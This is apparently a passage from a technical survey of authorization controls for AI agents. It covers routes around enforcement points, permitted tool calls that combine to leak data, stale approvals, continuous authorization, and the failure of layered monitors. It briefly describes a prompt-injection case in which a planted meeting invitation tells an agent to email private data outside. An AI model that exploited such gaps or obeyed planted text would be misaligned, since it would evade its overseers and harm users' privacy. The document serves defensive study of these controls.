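An enforcement point can control only the actions that pass through it. An assistant might need permission to add an event with the calendar tool, yet be able to add the same event without permission by editing the calendar file. Auto mode, Progent, CaMeL and PACE control only the calls that reach them, so they need something else to block the other routes. A sandbox can do this on the user's computer. MiniScope and the Airlock keep credentials away from the agent, which makes most other routes useless. A service that checks every request itself doesn't depend on the route, but it usually has less information about the task.

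### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to read the company's draft budget and tell Sam in purchasing whether there is enough money for new printers. The assistant needs permission to read the budget and to email Sam. The manager doesn't want Sam to learn anyone's salary, but those two permissions also allow the assistant to email Sam the salaries in the budget.

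A check that evaluates each call separately can't reliably prevent this, because it permits any sequence of calls that it permits individually. Suppose an agent reads the budget and then emails Sam a particular salary figure. The check has to permit the read for the task to work. It may well permit the email too, since the same email would be harmless if the figure came from a published pay scale. If it permits both, it also permits the read followed by the email. To refuse that sequence while still permitting each call by itself, the enforcement point needs a record of the read when it evaluates the email.

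Tracking only whether the assistant has read the budget leads to a rule that is too strict. If the assistant can't send any email afterward, it can't give Sam the answer the manager asked for. PACE loosened its provenance check because of the same conflict.

A better rule would depend on what the email reveals. CaMeL can establish that an email draws on the budget, even after a model has reworded the contents. But "yes, there is enough" and a full list of salaries both draw on the budget, so both carry the same tag. Surapani and colleagues note that this kind of tracking identifies an output's sources but doesn't measure how much the output reveals. CaMeL's program could require the reader to answer only "yes" or "no", which would work for the printers. If the manager also wanted Sam to get a short explanation, someone would have to decide which facts it could include, and a checker would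 have to recognise those facts in ordinary prose.

Small disclosures also add up. If Sam asks about ten purchases over a year, the ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible budgets. Each answer was acceptable on its own, but together they may reveal the budget fairly closely. Surapani and colleagues compare this to older database research, in which combinations of apparently safe queries exposed protected information. Defences from that field, such as auditing queries and adding random noise to answers, assume a fixed dataset and statistical questions. They don't transfer easily to an agent that combines emails, calendars and documents, where random errors could make an answer useless.

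Limits on money or quantities are more manageable because a system can keep a total. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the task to two others, each with a limit of one. Both respect their own limits, yet together they can buy two items. A shared record can prevent this by requiring

bought + reserved + requested ≤ limit.

The system has to check the total and reserve the item in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last one. Even then, a shop may fail to reply to an order. If the system releases the reservation, the agent could buy a second item, but keeping it may block a legitimate purchase. Giving each order an identifier lets a shop recognise an exact retry. But an agent that gets no reply may change the order or try another shop, and the new request would have a new identifier.

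Rules about combinations also bring back the problem of listing every danger. A list of forbidden combinations is a blocklist, and even 30 tools make 870 ordered pairs to consider. CaMeL instead uses an allowlist of sequences. It permits only those in a program written beforehand, so it cannot complete tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Proof-Carrying Contracts set a condition that must hold after any sequence, such as total spending of at most 2,000 euros. This works when the enforcement point can check the condition from its own records, but it cannot use those records to work out everything Sam could infer.

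### Approvals that outlive their conditions

Suppose a user approves an email inviting her team to a meeting, then cancels the meeting while the email is still waiting in a queue. Her approval was genuine, but the reason for it no longer holds.

AP2's mandates and other time-limited approvals reduce this risk, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. A call that was appropriate as the first step may also be wrong as the fiftieth. Shorter time limits lead to more prompts, which encourage users to choose "remember my approval" and so create another stale permission. Explanation-bound execution, which rejects outdated versions of a request, would stop the invitation if the server's record included the cancellation.

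Withdrawing permission also achieves less as an action proceeds. Zhou and Zhang explain that a system can block future reads of a document but needs separate controls on copies the agent has already made. Once the agent has submitted a request to another service, cancelling its credential doesn't cancel the request, and nobody can take back information that has reached its recipient.

### Continuous authorization

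A permission can become unjustified even when the user and the agent haven't changed. Suppose a company lets an agent trade shares without supervision because it performed well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market becomes far more volatile, the test results are still genuine, but they are weak evidence of how the agent will perform now. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that a system should then reduce the agent's authority automatically, and restore it when there is suitable evidence again.

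In the proposed system, a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ describes the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A policy sets the agent's current limits according to what the remaining evidence supports, and these limits can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent acts for. Whenever the limits change, the system increases a version number. Each approved action carries the number that was current at the time, and the enforcement point refuses the action if the number is out of date. If the system approved an order under version 41 and the limits changed while it waited in a queue, the order would need a new approval under version 42.

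Shajari tested this on a trading program with a simulated broker. At first the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, although its ceiling was $30,000. When the market moved outside the tested conditions, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades. It regained its authority when the market returned to the tested conditions. The system refused an order approved before the agent's authority was reduced, and it ignored an irrelevant change to a dashboard's colours.

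The other controls mostly check whether an action fits a permission, while this one also checks whether the permission is still justified. This is useful because companies often change the models behind their agents. For example, some weaker models update Progent's rules badly. A company that switched to one of them would have good reason to turn the updates off, but nothing in the rules would prompt it to.

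The evidence for continuous authorization is still limited. Shajari's tests are scripted scenarios in one prototype, so they mainly show that the program follows its design. The reported time to revise the agent's authority, less than four microseconds, comes from a different configuration and excludes the time spent collecting evidence. The system checks old orders just before they reach the broker. If the limits change after that check, an order can still go through unless the broker takes part in a final comparison.

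A more basic difficulty is that the system has to detect the relevant change, and someone must have specified which evidence depends on it. A change that nobody listed leaves the agent's authority as it was, just as a blocklist permits any action that nobody listed. The evidence also doesn't determine the right response. Given the same evidence, one policy in the tests ended live trading and set a $1,000 limit, while another allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The design also keeps one version number for all of an agent's limits, so changing one limit invalidates unrelated pending approvals.

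### What the controls cost

Approval prompts interrupt the user most. Sandboxes and MiniScope reduce interruptions by covering many actions with one decision, and AP2 requires one approval per purchase or set of purchases. Proof-Carrying Contracts need people's attention mainly before the work starts. But each decision matters more when there are fewer of them, so a careless decision about a whole mailbox does more damage than one about a single email.

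Refusal of legitimate actions is a larger problem for designs that restrict how the agent uses what it reads, such as CaMeL. It is also harder to compare because, according to Surapani and colleagues, studies almost always omit how often a control refuses such actions. Even when researchers report a drop in completed tasks, the cause may be a refusal, a poor plan or a tool that the system can't use properly.

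Users of auto mode and Auto-review have few rules to write because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of them. Someone who knows the organisation's tools and data has to write Progent's general rules and CaMeL's data policies. Proof-Carrying Contracts require the most preparation, since each tool needs a formal model as well as clauses that limit its use. That work could be worthwhile for a payment tool with thousands of users but is hardly worthwhile for a script that one person runs once.

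The computing overhead depends largely on how often a control calls a language model. In Progent, almost all the added time comes from writing and updating the rules, while CaMeL's main overhead is its extra tokens. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking a call's purpose, provenance and chain of authority could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Checking 200 calls at 100 milliseconds each would add 20 seconds to a task. Reusing earlier decisions or skipping checks on calls that seem harmless would save time, but both can leave gaps in protection.

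Some controls also require other people to change their software. An individual can turn on a sandbox or auto mode alone, but single-use approvals need a service that stores and checks them, and AP2 needs merchants and payment companies to take part. Surapani and colleagues observe that tool operators would bear much of the cost of these changes, while the organisations using the agents would gain the accountability. They say the same division slowed the adoption of website security certificates and email authentication.

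### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The 17% for auto mode is a share of real actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Progent's 1.0% is a share of simulated attacks that succeeded from start to finish. To succeed, an attack first has to mislead the agent and then get past the control, so

attack success = share of attacks that mislead the agent × share of those that the control misses.

Suppose one agent falls for 40% of attacks, and its control misses 2.5% of the resulting dangerous actions. Another falls for 2%, and its control misses half of the resulting actions. Attacks succeed 1% of the time against both, but the second control is 20 times as likely to miss a dangerous action.

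Error rates for harmless work have the same problem. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, which can't be compared directly with the share of tasks that CaMeL failed. If errors were independent, a task with 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). The share of tasks that fail could be lower, because the agent may recover from a refusal by trying another method. Converting one measure into the other would require knowing how many calls each task needs and how often the agent recovers.

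The cases also vary in difficulty, as the tests of auto mode on ordinary work and on deliberately ambiguous requests showed. A fair comparison would run the same model on the same tasks and attacks with each control in turn. The PACE tests did this for PACE and CaMeL, although PACE's own developers ran them.

### Measuring what remains possible

Imagine two assistants, each with the task of sending a summary to Alice. One has a credential that works only for emails to Alice, and the other has a credential for emails to anyone. If both send the summary correctly, a test of their behaviour gives them the same score. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose measuring the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agents do. Let E be all the effects that the controls would allow, and P all those that the approved policy permits. The controls preserve the policy if

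E ⊆ P.

The excess, E \ P, is empty for the first assistant, but for the second it includes an email to every other address.

To test this, Zhou and Zhang would give each task an explicit grant and separate rules for judging the recorded effects, so that the agent could use any plan that stayed within the grant. The test environment would introduce changes such as a withdrawn permission, a lost reply or two simultaneous requests, because successful runs seldom expose coordination failures. The results would distinguish unauthorised attempts that the controls blocked, violations that went through, and permitted plans that the controls wrongly refused. The researchers would also look for permissions the agent held but never used.

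No benchmark of this kind exists yet. E will be easier to determine for some designs than for others. With written rules, a solver like Progent's can sometimes compare the two sets. With a reviewing model, testers can only sample what it would approve, as *Ajar* did with auto mode, because nobody can list everything it would approve.

A count of possible effects would also need weights, because one unnecessary email address matters less than the power to delete a database. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that no standard benchmark scores a defence by the seriousness of the authority an attacker could reach. Estimating how often an agent would use any excess authority still requires tests of its behaviour.

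### Seven requirements and their gaps

In a September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for agent authorization. They rated ten families of mechanisms against each requirement on a scale of none, partial, substantial and complete. The table gives the best rating any family received.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Best rating | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every action traces back through a verified chain to a person | Substantial | Each organisation can verify only its own part of the chain |
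| Explicit delegation | The grant names its operations, resources, recipients, duration and purpose | Substantial | Services have no common way to check a task described in ordinary language |
| Attenuation | Nobody passes on more authority than they received | Complete | A recipient can't verify this when systems describe permissions differently |
| Limits on combined use | The task limits what the agent can learn through several permitted steps | Partial | No mechanism compares the total use of information with the task |
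| Validity over time | Authority changes or ends with the task | Substantial | Tokens expire by the clock, and withdrawal may not reach subagents or pending calls |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent component can stop every call | Complete | No standard ensures that every call passes through one |
| Reliable audit | Records resist tampering and link each action to a person | Substantial | Organisations can't easily combine their records |

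A rating of "complete" covers only the job a mechanism is designed to do. Sandboxing received this rating for runtime enforcement because it fully controls access to the computer, but it can't determine whether an email is part of the user's task. Two of the four researchers made the ratings, and they initially disagreed on nine of the 70. The researchers note that finding no mechanism in their 89 sources doesn't prove that none exists.

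The review then applies the requirements to three arrangements: the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools) with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and an imagined workflow between two organisations. All three received the lowest rating for attenuation and for limits on combined use. Surapani and colleagues attribute this to the credential passed between the components, which identifies the caller but not the task.

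They suggest that limits on combined use are less urgent for a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation. That seems too relaxed, since the assistant with the budget is such an agent and needs only two tools to disclose the salaries. A system could also meet all seven requirements and still refuse most of what its users ask for, so anyone who uses the requirements to compare products should measure coverage separately.

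### How layers combine

Two controls complement each other when they have different information. Surapani and colleagues trace a request to summarize the week's meetings, where one invitation contains a planted instruction to send private data to an outside address. A check beside the model receives the proposed email, but can't link it to the invitation unless another component supplies that fact. A check in the email tool can refuse outside recipients, but can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. The mail service receives a valid credential along with the address. Only provenance tracking across the whole task can connect the email with the invitation, and only a check at the mail service can stop an email sent by another route, so the two work well together.

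The benefit of a second layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Two controls that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same actions. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands falls between these extremes. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to help where the automatic check had failed.

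Layers that look separate may still depend on the same information or person. If a company's list of approved suppliers contains a wrong account number, a Progent rule, a limit in a payment mandate and a formal proof could all permit a payment to that account. A bank that compares the account number with the supplier's name could catch the mistake because it has another source of information. Planted text may mislead both the agent and a second model that reads it, and three approval prompts in a row all depend on the same user, who may be tired.

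Some layers are also outside a company's control. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: agents governed by one organisation, agents that share an environment under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. They argue that the necessary controls are further out of the deploying organisation's reach in each successive setting. A company can install its own sandbox and write its own rules, but it can't make a shop recognise a duplicate order.
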